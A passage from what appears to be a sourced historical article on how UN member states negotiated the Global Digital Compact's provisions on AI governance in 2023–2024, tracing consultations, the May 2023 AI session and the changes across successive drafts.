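# The UN Global Digital Compact consultations and their session on artificial intelligence, 2023–2024

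## Where the Compact came from and how the UN negotiated it

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement among United Nations member states on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to the longer Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and AI. On AI, member states mainly promised to set up an international scientific panel and hold a regular global dialogue on governance.

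Pairs of ambassadors, whom the UN calls co-facilitators, prepared the text over almost two years. In 2023 they consulted governments and stakeholders, the UN's word for everyone else with an interest, including companies, civil society groups, academics, engineers' bodies and international organisations. One three-hour session, on 25 May 2023, dealt with AI and other emerging technologies. Several of the Compact's ideas about AI had been circulating in UN documents for years before that session, so judging how much such meetings shaped the Compact requires comparing it with those earlier documents.

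### From a panel's report to a proposal

In July 2018 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired it, and its 20 members served in their personal capacities. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, contains the earliest version of the idea for the Compact. It suggested that the UN mark its 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation", a statement of shared values, principles and objectives. On AI, the panel said that people should be able to get an explanation of an autonomous system's decisions and that a human should be accountable for its use. It also said that audits and certification schemes should check such systems against engineering and ethical standards, and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

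Guterres responded in May 2020 with the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). He reported that the panel's AI recommendation had drawn hundreds of responses. He saw three problems: developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI; more than 160 sets of AI principles existed worldwide, with no common platform to bring them together; and public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology. He proposed an advisory body on AI made up of governments, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. An expert group with a similar task, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, was not set up until October 2023.

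Guterres was complaining about the missing platform three years before the AI session. A global dialogue on AI governance is an obvious answer to that complaint.

The anniversary did bring a pledge to improve digital cooperation, though only as one of 12 commitments in a general political declaration. In the same declaration, member states asked Guterres to come back with recommendations. He presented them to the General Assembly, the body in which every member state has a seat, on 10 September 2021, in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). There he proposed a Summit of the Future and, as one product of it, a Global Digital Compact. He suggested seven matters for the Compact to take up:

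- connecting all people, and all schools, to the internet;
- avoiding the fragmentation of the internet;
- protecting data;
- applying human rights online;
- accountability criteria for discrimination and misleading content;
- promoting the regulation of AI;
- treating the digital commons as a global public good.

AI gets only one sentence in the body of the report, at the end of a paragraph, where Guterres wrote that the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to align it with shared global values. That sentence was published more than fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the first two co-facilitators were also in post before the release. The chatbot boom therefore can't explain why AI was on the agenda.

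It probably does explain why AI rose up the agenda. In the issues paper that the United Nations (2023) published on 1 September 2023, the co-facilitators wrote that at the start of that year they "could not have imagined" how technological developments would capture the public imagination, giving AI as the example.

The Compact's provisions on AI are therefore not evidence that the consultations put them there. Better evidence would be a specific idea or phrase that first appeared in the consultations, was missing from Guterres's own proposals, and made it into the drafts.

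### Who did what

Guterres could make proposals for the Compact but had no vote on it. His formal contribution during the process was the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy brief 5* (2023), which he offered as input to the states' preparations. It came out in May 2023, while the consultations were still running.

He also had a less formal channel through the Envoy on Technology, a post he had announced in the 2020 road map to advise the UN's leadership and serve as a first point of contact for governments, industry and civil society. Amandeep Singh Gill, a professor at the Geneva Graduate Institute, took over the post from an acting envoy in 2022. His office ran a written consultation on the Compact that stayed open until 30 April 2023. It also assisted the co-facilitators, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC AN Proactive Advice UN Global Digital Compact Process* (2023).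 The coalition is a group of governments that includes Sweden, and its advisory network, whose members come from civil society, universities and companies, wrote the paper for it. So the staff of the official who had proposed the Compact were helping the ambassadors who would draft it. This plausibly gave his ideas an easier path into the text than any outside group had, though the arrangement alone doesn't prove it.

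The President of the General Assembly, who holds office for a year, chose the co-facilitators and circulated their letters to governments. On 27 October 2022, Csaba Kőrösi appointed Anna Karin Eneström and Claver Gatete, the UN ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda. His successor, Dennis Francis, reappointed Eneström on 10 October 2023 and appointed Chola Milambo of Zambia in place of Gatete.

Francis gave no reason for the change in his letter, which the United Nations (2023) published. He said only that he had considered gender balance and geographical representation in making all the appointments, for this and other negotiations. A new appointment was due anyway, because on 1 September 2023 the UN General Assembly had asked its President, in *Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023), to name one person from a developed country and one from a developing country by the end of October. Gatete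 was also about to leave diplomacy in New York. Four days before Francis's letter, Guterres had announced him as the next head of the UN Economic Commission for Africa (United Nations, *Claver Gatete*, 2023). Neither the letter nor Guterres's announcement connects Gatete's new post to the change.

Co-facilitators have more influence than their title suggests. They chair the meetings, decide which questions to ask participants, summarise what they heard and write every draft, but only member states can agree the text.

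Stakeholders had reason to be disappointed by this last point. In the 2021 United Nations report, Guterres had imagined governments, the private sector and civil society agreeing on the Compact together, and people who follow internet policy took him at his word. *Ensuring a Multistakeholder Approach to the Global Digital Compact* (2022), by advisers to the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual forum on internet policy, described a Compact developed through a "multistakeholder" track, in which stakeholders take part alongside governments. Civil society groups later wrote to Eneström and Gatete in a joint letter, APC's *Civil Society Participation in the United Nations Global Digital Compact Process*. They thanked the two ambassadors for trying to enable a multistakeholder process and set out their concerns about how it was going.

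The UN General Assembly decision of September 2023 provided for "open, transparent and inclusive intergovernmental consultations", and for the Compact to become part of the Pact only if governments agreed on it. States adopted the decision without a vote, on the same day that the issues paper summing up the open consultations came out. Francis asked the new co-facilitators to make sure that stakeholders took part meaningfully, but governments would now make the decisions, and stakeholders could only advise and lobby.

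### How the text took shape

The process began with informal consultations, meetings at which delegations give their views but take no decisions. The first, on 30 January 2023, was for governments. Civil society, young people and academics had theirs on 3 February, and companies and the technical community on 10 February. Eight meetings on single themes followed, which the UN called deep dives. *Proposed roadmap for intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact* (Eneström and Gatete, 2023) had set aside ten days for these, but they took six, and AI shared a day with digital trust and security. The ambassadors sent out guiding questions beforehand and invited speakers to introduce each topic. Stakeholders could register online and take part remotely.

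The co-facilitators then released an issues paper in September 2023, which gave their own assessment of what they had heard. This was the first stage at which points raised in the consultations could be left out, and any that the two ambassadors did leave out had to be raised again to reach the Compact's text.

The second pair of co-facilitators started again with consultations in February and March 2024, this time on separate days for governments and for stakeholders. Between the two rounds they published "structural elements", an outline of the Compact's likely parts. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, lists a preamble, a set of principles, commitments in four areas and a section on follow-up. One of the four areas was governing emerging technologies, including AI. The co-facilitators stressed that the outline was not proposed wording. Anyone could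 comment in writing until 8 March.

On 1 April the co-facilitators issued the zero draft, the first full text, so called because nobody had negotiated it yet. Governments then went through it in a series of meetings called readings, where delegations asked for additions, deletions and weaker or stronger verbs. The co-facilitators looked for wording that most could accept and issued successive revisions, numbered Rev.1 to Rev.4. Stakeholders were not negotiating at this stage. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* web page lists four online sessions for them between April and August 2024, totalling six and a half hours.

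The third revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) went out to governments under a silence procedure, which drafters can use when they think a text is close to agreement. They send the text to every delegation with a deadline, usually a few days away, and it counts as agreed if no state objects by then. A state that objects "breaks silence", and the text goes back to negotiation.

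Nobody counts supporters, so one government can block a clause that 190 others like. But a government that breaks silence becomes the one holding up a package that everyone else could accept, so governments tend to do it only over things they care about a good deal. A government's silence therefore shows that it could tolerate a sentence, but gives little indication of whether it wanted it.

Adoption by consensus similarly means that no state insists on a vote on the text, even if some states do not favour it. The Assembly had decided in 2022 that states should agree the Pact by consensus before the summit, leaving the leaders to approve a finished document. The leaders approved it on 22 September 2024, after a procedural vote defeated a late Russian challenge.

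### What "non-binding" means in practice

The Compact is a General Assembly resolution rather than a treaty, so governments did not sign or ratify it. No court can enforce it, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty beyond criticism. The "commitments and actions we undertake" that leaders refer to in the United Nations' adopted *Global Digital Compact* are political promises. The existing law that the Compact cites, such as the UN Charter and human rights treaties, still binds states as before.

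The leaders also limited the Compact to the non-military domain, so it does not cover lethal autonomous weapons. Guterres had called for a ban on these weapons and linked that call to the 2019 panel's statement on life-and-death decisions.

The Assembly can't order a government to regulate AI companies, but such a text can have fairly direct effects within the UN, because the Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff and create new UN bodies. A promise to set up a panel or hold a meeting is thus much easier to carry out, and to check, than a promise by 193 governments to make AI safe or fair. This is a good reason to watch the scientific panel and the global dialogue more closely than the Compact's general language on AI.

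The main stages, from the first appointment to adoption, were these:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Appointment of Eneström (Sweden) and Gatete (Rwanda) |
| 30 January–10 February 2023 | Opening informal consultations |
| 27 March–14 June 2023 | Eight deep dives, with AI on 25 May |
| May 2023 | Secretary-General's policy brief |
| 1 September 2023 | Issues paper; Assembly decision on the summit's scope |
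| 10 October 2023 | Appointment of Eneström (Sweden) and Milambo (Zambia) |
| 12 February–1 March 2024 | Two further rounds of consultations; structural elements |
| 1 April 2024 | Zero draft |
| April–September 2024 | Negotiations among governments; Rev.1 to Rev.4 |
| 22 September 2024 | Adoption at the Summit of the Future |

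## The 2023 consultations and the AI session of 25 May

On 22 February 2023, after the three opening meetings, Eneström and Gatete sent out a calendar of deep dives on eight themes. Seven closely match the seven topics that Guterres had suggested for the Compact in 2021. The eighth was the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the development targets that UN members set for 2030. The opening meetings did not change the agenda much.

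In the written consultation, respondents could comment under the same seven headings from Guterres, one of which was the regulation of AI, and add a topic of their own. Under each heading they could propose principles for everyone to follow and commitments to put those principles into practice. Eneström and Gatete extended the deadline to 30 April. In a letter to stakeholders a year later, the co-facilitators reported over 550 inputs to the process, representing more than 6,000 entities (United Nations, 2024). Many of these probably covered AI, since the consultation asked about it.

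### What the submissions asked for on AI

Diplomats from the European Union's member states agreed on the EU's submission on 8 March, according to the Council of the European Union's *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). In the chapter on AI, the European Union (2023) mostly described its own draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems by the harm they could do. The draft banned a few uses, such as general social scoring by public authorities. It required high-risk systems to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. People using a chatbot had to know they were dealing with a machine, and low-risk systems were subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

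The EU expected the Compact to reflect a "human-centric and balanced approach" to AI at every stage from design to use, but it did not ask the UN to copy the act. It was more specific about lethal autonomous weapons, saying that humans must decide on the use of lethal force and remain accountable for it, and that the Compact should reflect this. Leaders later confined the Compact to the non-military domain, so the EU's position on these weapons was left out.

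Microsoft (2023) took a position on regulation close to the EU's. It wanted the Compact to call on governments, civil society and industry to put laws, norms and standards for AI in place, and it accepted that self-regulation would fall short because some organisations would not behave responsibly by choice. It argued that regulators should concentrate on the riskiest applications, tell companies what to achieve rather than how to achieve it, and align their rules with international norms, including the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Since Microsoft looked to the OECD for norms, it had no obvious need for a new UN body on AI, and neither it nor the EU proposed one in its chapter on AI.

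The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (2023), a think tank in Geneva, chose to focus on AI governance after three workshops with academics, national delegates, companies, international officials and civil society. It then analysed the submissions others had made by 31 January and wrote its own to complement them.

The Southern Alliance, made up of groups from Brazil, Bolivia, India, Kenya and other African countries, submitted a list of principles for regulating AI. One of its members, Data Privacy Brasil (2023), drew on that list in a speech it prepared for the AI session. Data Privacy Brasil wanted binding rules and an authority that could punish companies for breaking them. Developers would have to assess an algorithm's impact before anyone used it, with public participation. Like the EU, Data Privacy Brasil wanted obligations to increase with the level of risk, but it wanted people's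 rights to increase as well. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for public safety.

### How the AI session came to last three hours

The United Nations' *Roadmap for the intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact* (2023) originally gave each theme a day to itself, with AI on 2 June. The sessions that the United Nations lists as having taken place look different in the second half:

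| Theme | February plan | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Digital inclusion and connectivity | 27 March | 27 March |
| Internet governance | 13 April | 13 April |
| Data protection | 24 April | 24 April |
| Human rights online | 8 May | 8 May |
| AI and other emerging technologies | 2 June | 25 May, morning |
| Digital trust and security | 25 May | 25 May, afternoon |
| Global digital commons | 9 June | 14 June, morning |
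| Accelerating progress on the SDGs | 14 June | 14 June, afternoon |

The first three deep dives had not needed their full six hours, so on 2 May the co-facilitators cut the remaining ones to three hours each. This allowed two themes to share a day and brought the AI session forward by eight days.

The cut in session length affected civil society groups most, because they had mostly spoken in the last part of the longer sessions, often around the fourth hour, which no longer existed. At the human rights session on 8 May, many groups with confirmed speaking slots did not get to speak. Thirty-five organisations complained about this in the letter that APC published, dated 24 May, the day before the AI session. They asked the co-facilitators to reserve part of each session for civil society, circulate a summary afterwards and post all written statements in one place.

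On 19 May, Eneström and Gatete (2023) sent out the details of the AI session. It would run from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Conference Room 1 at UN headquarters in New York. Government delegates could watch remotely but had to be in the room to speak, while stakeholders could take part online. Each state had three minutes to speak. At three minutes each, at most 60 of the UN's 193 member states could speak during the session.

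The co-facilitators attached three guiding questions:

- How can we move from principles to practical measures for applying AI in different contexts, and how can these be aligned?
- How can regulators and innovators promote new technologies together while protecting safety, human agency and fundamental rights?
- What measures would ensure that AI and other emerging technologies promote the SDGs?

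A delegate could answer all three fully without considering whether the world needed a new institution for AI.

### What speakers told the session

Two briefers were due to introduce the topic: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and a Microsoft representative whom the co-facilitators did not name. They had instructions to give context for the discussion and not to speak only for their own organisations. Nobody seems to have published their remarks.

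Marcus had testified about AI to the US Senate on 16 May. He also told Fox News, in *AI expert taps UN officials*, that he was consulting people at the UN and UNESCO, its education and science agency, about creating a new international agency. He may well have repeated the idea to the delegates on 25 May, but this is a guess.

The rest of the session is also poorly documented. The UN's web page on the process links to a recording of the governments' meeting on 30 January but not to one of the AI session. The closest thing to minutes is a short summary from the United Nations Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, whose secretariat attended the deep dives. According to the summary, speakers wanted scientists, governments and companies from around the world to work together on AI and its regulation. They stressed fairness, accountability and transparency, raised misinformation as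 a problem, and wanted developing countries included.

The secretariat's summary includes only a few individual contributions. Amir Dossal, one of the commissioners, proposed a portal where developing countries could find suppliers, expertise and funding. UNESCO argued that governments needed to rebuild their capacity to handle AI's effects on human rights, and to build their own technologies. Participants also heard about Barbados's work on a common Caribbean framework for information technology. Because the secretariat reported mainly on the commission's members, its summary does not reliably show how many speakers held each view.

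Some speakers published their statements, which are more informative. Cuba's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77 (G77), a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries. Guevara Rodríguez (2023), in *Statement of the Group of 77 and China*, began with unequal access to technology and treated AI governance largely as a question of access. He cited a UN estimate that AI might contribute $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and said developing countries would need better digital infrastructure, especially fast internet connections. He said the Compact could explore norms, principles and regulatory standards for using AI in development, provided that developing countries participated effectively. He also wanted it to consider an international technology framework, which might give these countries preferential access to advanced technologies and end "discriminatory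 restrictions".

Singapore's delegate endorsed the G77's call for an action-oriented Compact and made three proposals. Wong (2023), in *Intervention by First Secretary Matthew Wong of Singapore*, proposed supporting AI projects that serve the SDGs, along the lines of AI for Good, a platform run by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. He suggested that UN agencies work with interested states and stakeholders to develop free tools for testing AI systems. He also asked for investment in infrastructure for exchanging data securely across borders. Singapore had its own product to show for each proposal, including A.I. Verify, a toolkit that lets organisations check their systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. In a fairly direct answer to the first guiding question, Wong argued that common tools could also make different countries' governance schemes compatible, because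 each country could trust that a system had passed adequate tests.

Denmark's delegate put more weight on law. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Digital Compact deep dive on AI and emerging technologies* calls for responsibility and regulation along the whole chain, from AI developers to users. The delegate also conceded that governments' understanding of generative AI "remains limited".

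The most far-reaching requests in these texts came from Casas-Zamora (2023), the head of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. In his *Statement at the Global Digital Compact informal consultation*, he warned that unrestrained competition to develop AI put "the future of our species" at risk. He wanted humans to keep ultimate control over fundamental collective decisions, particularly political and military ones. He also asked for the Compact to consider a comprehensive, legally binding convention on AI, an idea he credited to an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

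Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that had signed the letter of 24 May, also published a statement for the session, *Statement by Derechos Digitales at UN Global Digital Compact* (de Souza, 2023). A published statement does not prove that a group got to speak. Data Privacy Brasil, for example, had registered and written its speech but did not get the floor, so it published the text afterwards. Its complaint that states, UN agencies and companies had received preference over human rights groups repeats the 24 May letter almost word for word.

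The four statements by Cuba, Singapore, Denmark and International IDEA contain no proposal for a scientific panel on AI, and neither does the Broadband Commission's summary. Speakers came closer to the idea of the global dialogue, since they wanted governments and stakeholders to talk to each other about AI, and Casas-Zamora asked the Compact to encourage "genuine multi-stakeholder conversations". But nobody in these texts proposed a regular UN meeting on AI governance.

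### The Secretary-General's policy brief

Guterres was preparing his proposals at the same time. His policy brief is dated 25 April 2023, the UN's library dates its publication to May, and he formally launched it on 5 June, as Xinhua's *UN chief launches 3 policy briefs on Our Common Agenda* (2023) reported. If the April date is right, he had written the brief a month before the AI session, so the session is unlikely to have influenced it. The brief could have influenced the session, but none of the four published statements refers to it.

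In the United Nations brief, Guterres argued that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were explainable and reliable. He wrote that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He did not think industry could regulate itself, and he noted that the many existing sets of AI principles had much in common. As in 2020, he thought a shared place to discuss them was missing: "a global, multidisciplinary conversation" to examine how people were applying AI and to align their approaches.

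His suggestions to governments were more concrete than most of what survives from the session:

- Start a joint research effort with industry to make AI systems safe, fair, interpretable and aligned with human values.
- Consider requiring that a minimum share of investment in AI go to governance and alignment, and consider a fund for research on existential risks.
- Create a high-level advisory body in which experts from governments, UN entities, industry, universities and civil society would meet regularly, compare ways of governing AI and offer recommendations.
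- Agree guidelines with industry for particular sectors, and train regulators and judges.
- Consider banning uses of technology that cannot be justified under international human rights law.

At the launch he said that work on the advisory body would begin by the end of the year. He said the options it presented "could include an AI Accord", as quoted in Macau Business' *UN chief proposes Global Digital Compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*.

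Guterres also proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the whole Compact. He would convene it, and governments, companies and civil society would take part. The forum would review progress on the Compact's commitments, share lessons and point out gaps, but it would not negotiate anything. Existing bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum would continue their work, and the new forum would connect them. An advisory group drawn from states, stakeholders and UN entities would help set the agenda, and the UN Secretariat would supply an annual report.

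Guterres's proposal anticipated much of the later global dialogue on AI. It envisaged a recurring meeting, open to stakeholders, where participants would exchange experience without negotiating a text, but it was not limited to AI. His proposed advisory body is a weaker precedent for the scientific panel. It would have included academics, but its job was to compare rules and recommend policy, whereas a scientific panel would assess evidence about the technology itself.

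Guterres offered his ideas as a basis for discussion in the consultations, but some of his themes did not match those of the deep dives. In August, the Freedom Online Coalition's advisers were still complaining that it was unclear how his ideas related to the consultations.

### The issues paper of September 2023

Eneström and Gatete wrote four sentences about AI in the three-page issues paper that the United Nations published on 1 September. They began by calling AI "another key issue" that was emerging for the Compact. AI had been on Guterres's list from the start, so this description reflects how much attention it was getting by then.

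They then wrote that participants had acknowledged AI's benefits for productivity, value creation, the digital economy and the SDGs. This clause fits the session well, since the third guiding question asked about the SDGs and both Singapore and the G77 devoted most of their time to development.

The same sentence continues with "a need to further a common understanding of the risks entailed". This partly matches Denmark's remark about how little governments understood and Casas-Zamora's warning about releasing AI without fully understanding its impact. Guterres had also complained in his brief that countries had yet to come together to identify the risks. The co-facilitators' clause is the closest their paragraph comes to a reason for having a scientific panel, but they did not propose any body to meet the need.

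The co-facilitators also wrote that regulation, standards and guardrails "were mentioned" as possible ways to address some risks. This easily matches the record, since Denmark, the G77 and International IDEA all spoke of regulation, and the EU and Microsoft raised it in writing. The wording is weak for a demand with such wide backing, and it covers everything from Singapore's voluntary self-testing to Casas-Zamora's proposed binding convention, which the co-facilitators left out.

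The last sentence uses stronger language, reporting "emphasis" on a human-centric approach and on "transparent and equitable risk-based approaches" to developing, using and governing AI. Transparency came up at the session, and "equitable" could reflect the G77's concerns, but none of the four published statements contains "human-centric" or "risk-based". The EU used both terms in its March submission, and Microsoft asked for risk-based regulation in April. The written submissions are therefore the better documented source for this sentence, although both terms were common enough in 2023 that someone at the session probably used them too.

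The issues paper mentions neither a scientific panel nor a global dialogue on AI. The two co-facilitators of the consultations also left out Guterres's advisory body and his Digital Cooperation Forum, which he had publicly launched three months earlier. Outside the AI paragraph, they acknowledged a need for regular review of the Compact but reported that participants did not want it to duplicate existing forums. The paper is so short that the omission doesn't prove nobody suggested a panel or a dialogue that spring, but the co-facilitators did not present either idea as something participants had asked for.

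## How the AI provisions changed in the 2024 drafts

### Where the scientific panel came from

The zero draft of April 2024 mentioned a scientific panel on AI, which the issues paper of September 2023 had not. The idea most likely came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts that Guterres appointed in October 2023. That December, the group published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which listed the functions that international institutions should perform for AI. The first was to regularly assess AI's future directions and implications. The experts had in mind an independent scientific process similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, and suggested it might report every six months.

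Under the zero draft, the panel would also report every six months. This interval probably came from the interim report, because it is very short for an international scientific body; the climate panel takes years over its main assessments.

The idea could also have passed easily between the Advisory Body and the Compact through the Envoy on Technology's office. The office served as the Advisory Body's secretariat and, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), wrote the Compact's drafts on the co-facilitators' behalf. DENIC runs Germany's .de internet domain, and its reports on UN negotiations are written by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy and a critic of the process. He gives no source for the claim that the office wrote the drafts.

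At least one government wanted something similar before the zero draft came out. According to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders (2024)* (2024), a set of AI-generated summaries whose publisher does not guarantee their accuracy, Brazil endorsed an international scientific body or forum at the first consultation under the new co-facilitators, on 12 February 2024. The body would build consensus on digital technologies, including AI, and advise on their social and economic effects. Brazil spoke two months after the interim report, so it may well have been supporting the Advisory Body's idea rather than offering its own.

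Other delegations addressed AI more generally that day. China called the UN the best place to discuss AI governance and offered its Global AI Governance Initiative as a starting point. Botswana, speaking for the African states, asked for finance, technology transfer and training, and worried that AI would deepen existing inequalities. In the *EU Statement* (2024), the EU's ambassador praised the interim report and called for a risk-based approach founded on human rights, but he did not ask for a panel.

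The co-facilitators' outline, called the "structural elements", came up for discussion on 29 February, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch No.2 Global Digital Policy intersecting with the UN* (2024). The zero draft followed on 1 April. Presenting it four days later, the co-facilitators said they had built on existing mechanisms but also proposed new arrangements, "especially in relation to artificial intelligence and emerging technologies", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*.

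### The drafts compared

The main AI provisions changed as follows:

| Version | Panel's reports | Members of the dialogue | AI fund | Safety standards among the shared aims | Non-military limit | UN's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Every six months, plus early warning | Experts from inside and outside government | $100 million | Yes | On AI safety standards only | "central" |
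| Rev.1, 15 May | No frequency | Government experts (a "contact group") | $100 million | Yes | None in the AI section | "vital" |
| Rev.2, 26 June | Annual | Member states | No sum | Yes | On AI and cybersecurity passages | "critical" |
| Rev.3, 11 July | No frequency | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Financing options only | No | On the whole Compact | "important" |
| Rev.4, 27 August | Panel kept | Dialogue kept | – | – | On the whole Compact | – |
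| Adopted text, 22 September | No frequency | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Voluntary financing options | No | On the whole Compact | "important" |

Rev.4 became public only as an unofficial copy. Its row in the table is based on a mailing-list discussion that Alexander (2024), of American University, started on 28 August. A dash means that nobody in that discussion raised the point. Alexander called the dialogue "annual", but neither Rev.3 nor the adopted text uses that word, so she was probably using the dialogue's earlier name.

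### The panel

Under the United Nations zero draft, the panel would have reported on AI every six months, issued early warnings when necessary, helped develop common definitions and assessment methods, and supported research partnerships between universities.

In Rev.1, the co-facilitators removed the early warning and the six-month interval. They also extended the panel's subject to other emerging technologies and asked it to contribute to "mitigation measures", which would have brought it closer to giving policy advice. Rev.2 dropped both additions and instead required the panel to publish annual reports and identify gaps in knowledge. Rev.3 removed the annual reports, leaving a panel that would "promote scientific understanding" by assessing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The adopted text added "Independent" to the panel's name.

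No published account names the government that objected to early warning or to a fixed timetable. The G77 is a clearer candidate for the source of the requirement of "balanced geographic representation", which first appeared in Rev.2. At the 2023 AI session, it had asked for developing countries to participate effectively in setting norms, and the new phrase is consistent with that request. This is weak evidence of influence, though, because UN negotiators ask for geographical balance in almost every new body.

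In a statement published on 1 July, the European Union (2024) said it looked forward to discussing the panel in more detail, but neither endorsed nor opposed it.

### The dialogue

Each of the first four drafts gave the dialogue a different membership. Under the zero draft, experts from civil society, universities, companies and the technical community would have met every year with officials from government AI safety institutes or similar offices. The United Nations text of Rev.1 changed this to an International Contact Group on AI Governance, for government experts only. Stakeholders would support the group's work from outside, partly through ITU's AI for Good Summit.

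ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, had pointed out in its comments on the zero draft that the text lacked forums between governments and that the Scientific Panel would be a non-governmental body. The contact group would have addressed that criticism. However, one foundation's comment is weak evidence, and some governments may have wanted the same thing.

Many stakeholders wanted a more multistakeholder approach. DENIC's July report described strong criticism of the zero draft, including its new AI processes, for favouring cooperation among governments. On 11 June, the human rights group Global Partners Digital asked in *GPD responds to Revision 1 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024) for the proposed new bodies to work in an inclusive and rights-based way. Two weeks later, the co-facilitators dropped the contact group but did not open the meeting to stakeholders.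 In Rev.2, the Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance "brings together Member States", with stakeholders supplying "inputs".

The EU then took up the issue in its response to Rev.2, saying it could not support "centralized multilateral structures that marginalise the multi-stakeholder approach". Rev.3, dated ten days after the response was published, opened the dialogue to "governments and all relevant stakeholders". The timing is consistent with EU influence, and the EU, unlike the civil society groups, could block the text. But the EU was speaking about digital governance in general, and no source shows that its objection caused the change. Even if it did, civil society may have helped to persuade the EU beforehand.

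Rev.3 also defined the dialogue less precisely. The co-facilitators cut the word "annual" and the stated purpose of building shared understandings and best practices. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, concluded that each change to the panel and the dialogue removed precision or scope. He is right about the timetables, but letting stakeholders into the dialogue widened its scope.

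The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) stated that the panel's work "could" inform the dialogue. The adopted text also drops this link, so governments promised two new bodies without saying how the two would relate to each other. They left the terms for both to a later negotiation, which the General Assembly concluded in August 2025.

### The fund

The zero draft asked Guterres to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. It was to start in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists. The money would pay for training, data sets and computing capacity. Rev.1 kept the $100 million target. Rev.2 dropped it but still asked Guterres to establish the fund, and to consult possible contributors and report on progress within a year.

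On 1 July the EU said it did "still not understand the added-value" of the fund, which it feared would divert scarce money from existing programmes. The word "still" implies that the EU had earlier doubts, which may also have contributed to the loss of the $100 million. In Rev.3 the co-facilitators removed the fund itself and only invited Guterres to develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider.

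The fund's removal is the change to the AI text with the best-documented objection behind it. The EU objected to the fund by name, and gave a reason, shortly before it disappeared from the text. This is consistent with EU influence but does not prove it, since other likely donors may have objected too.

Supporters of the fund had won back slightly stronger wording by September. In the text it adopted, the United Nations "requests" the financing options, which Rev.3 had only invited, and tells Guterres to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI. The Advisory Body's final report, published on 19 September, three days before the summit, recommended a fund, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The panel and the dialogue had already been in the drafts for months, so they cannot have come from the final report.

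### Safety standards, the UN's role and the military

Drafts up to Rev.2 would have committed governments to supporting interoperable "norms, safety standards as well as risk management". In Rev.3, governments would instead support compatible approaches to governance by sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. Every draft with published wording also called on standards organisations to develop AI standards that uphold safety, but the deleted words described something governments would do themselves. The deletion went against the EU's February statement, in which the EU had asked the UN to promote harmonised approaches to regulating AI.

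The co-facilitators weakened another commitment in smaller steps. In the zero draft, governments would "adhere to" UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Rev.1 called the recommendation a voluntary instrument, and from Rev.2 onwards governments only had to take it into account.

The adjective for the UN's role in AI governance weakened from "central" to "vital", then "critical" and finally "important". This was a modest defeat for China, which had wanted the UN to lead. It suits the EU's dislike of centralised structures, but the weakening began in May, before the EU's July statement. The verbs describing the role became stronger, from "supporting" AI governance in the zero draft to "shaping, enabling and supporting" it in the adopted text. A diplomat who wanted a stronger UN could see the stronger verbs as making up for the weaker adjective.

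The zero draft applied the non-military limit only to AI safety standards. Rev.2 included it four times, in passages on AI and cybersecurity. In Rev.3, the co-facilitators moved it to the opening paragraphs, where it covers every commitment in the Compact. They also removed a reference to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), a change Surasky found worrying.

The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, led by the United States and adopted in March 2024, covered only non-military AI. It contains the same list of eleven stages in an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", that entered the Compact in Rev.3, so it is fairly likely that the Compact's limit to non-military AI also came from the resolution. (A second resolution, led by China, followed in July and dealt with helping developing countries build AI capacity.) The Compact does not define the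 military domain, and one participant in the discussion that Alexander started wondered whether national security or operations against civil unrest would count as military.

### The two broken silences

The co-facilitators sent Rev.3 to governments on 12 July under the silence procedure. Delegates had 72 hours to object, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) puts the deadline at 3 p.m. on 16 July. Surasky also gives 16 July, but DENIC gives 17 July.

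More than ten states broke silence, including the United States, EU members, Australia, New Zealand and Russia, as did the G77 and China. The co-facilitators had evidently misjudged how close they were to agreement. Surasky reported that the text on internet governance, AI governance and follow-up arrangements went back to negotiation. He described the United States and China as opposed over how AI should develop, the EU as more inclined to restrict it than either, and developing countries as wanting AI treated as a global good.

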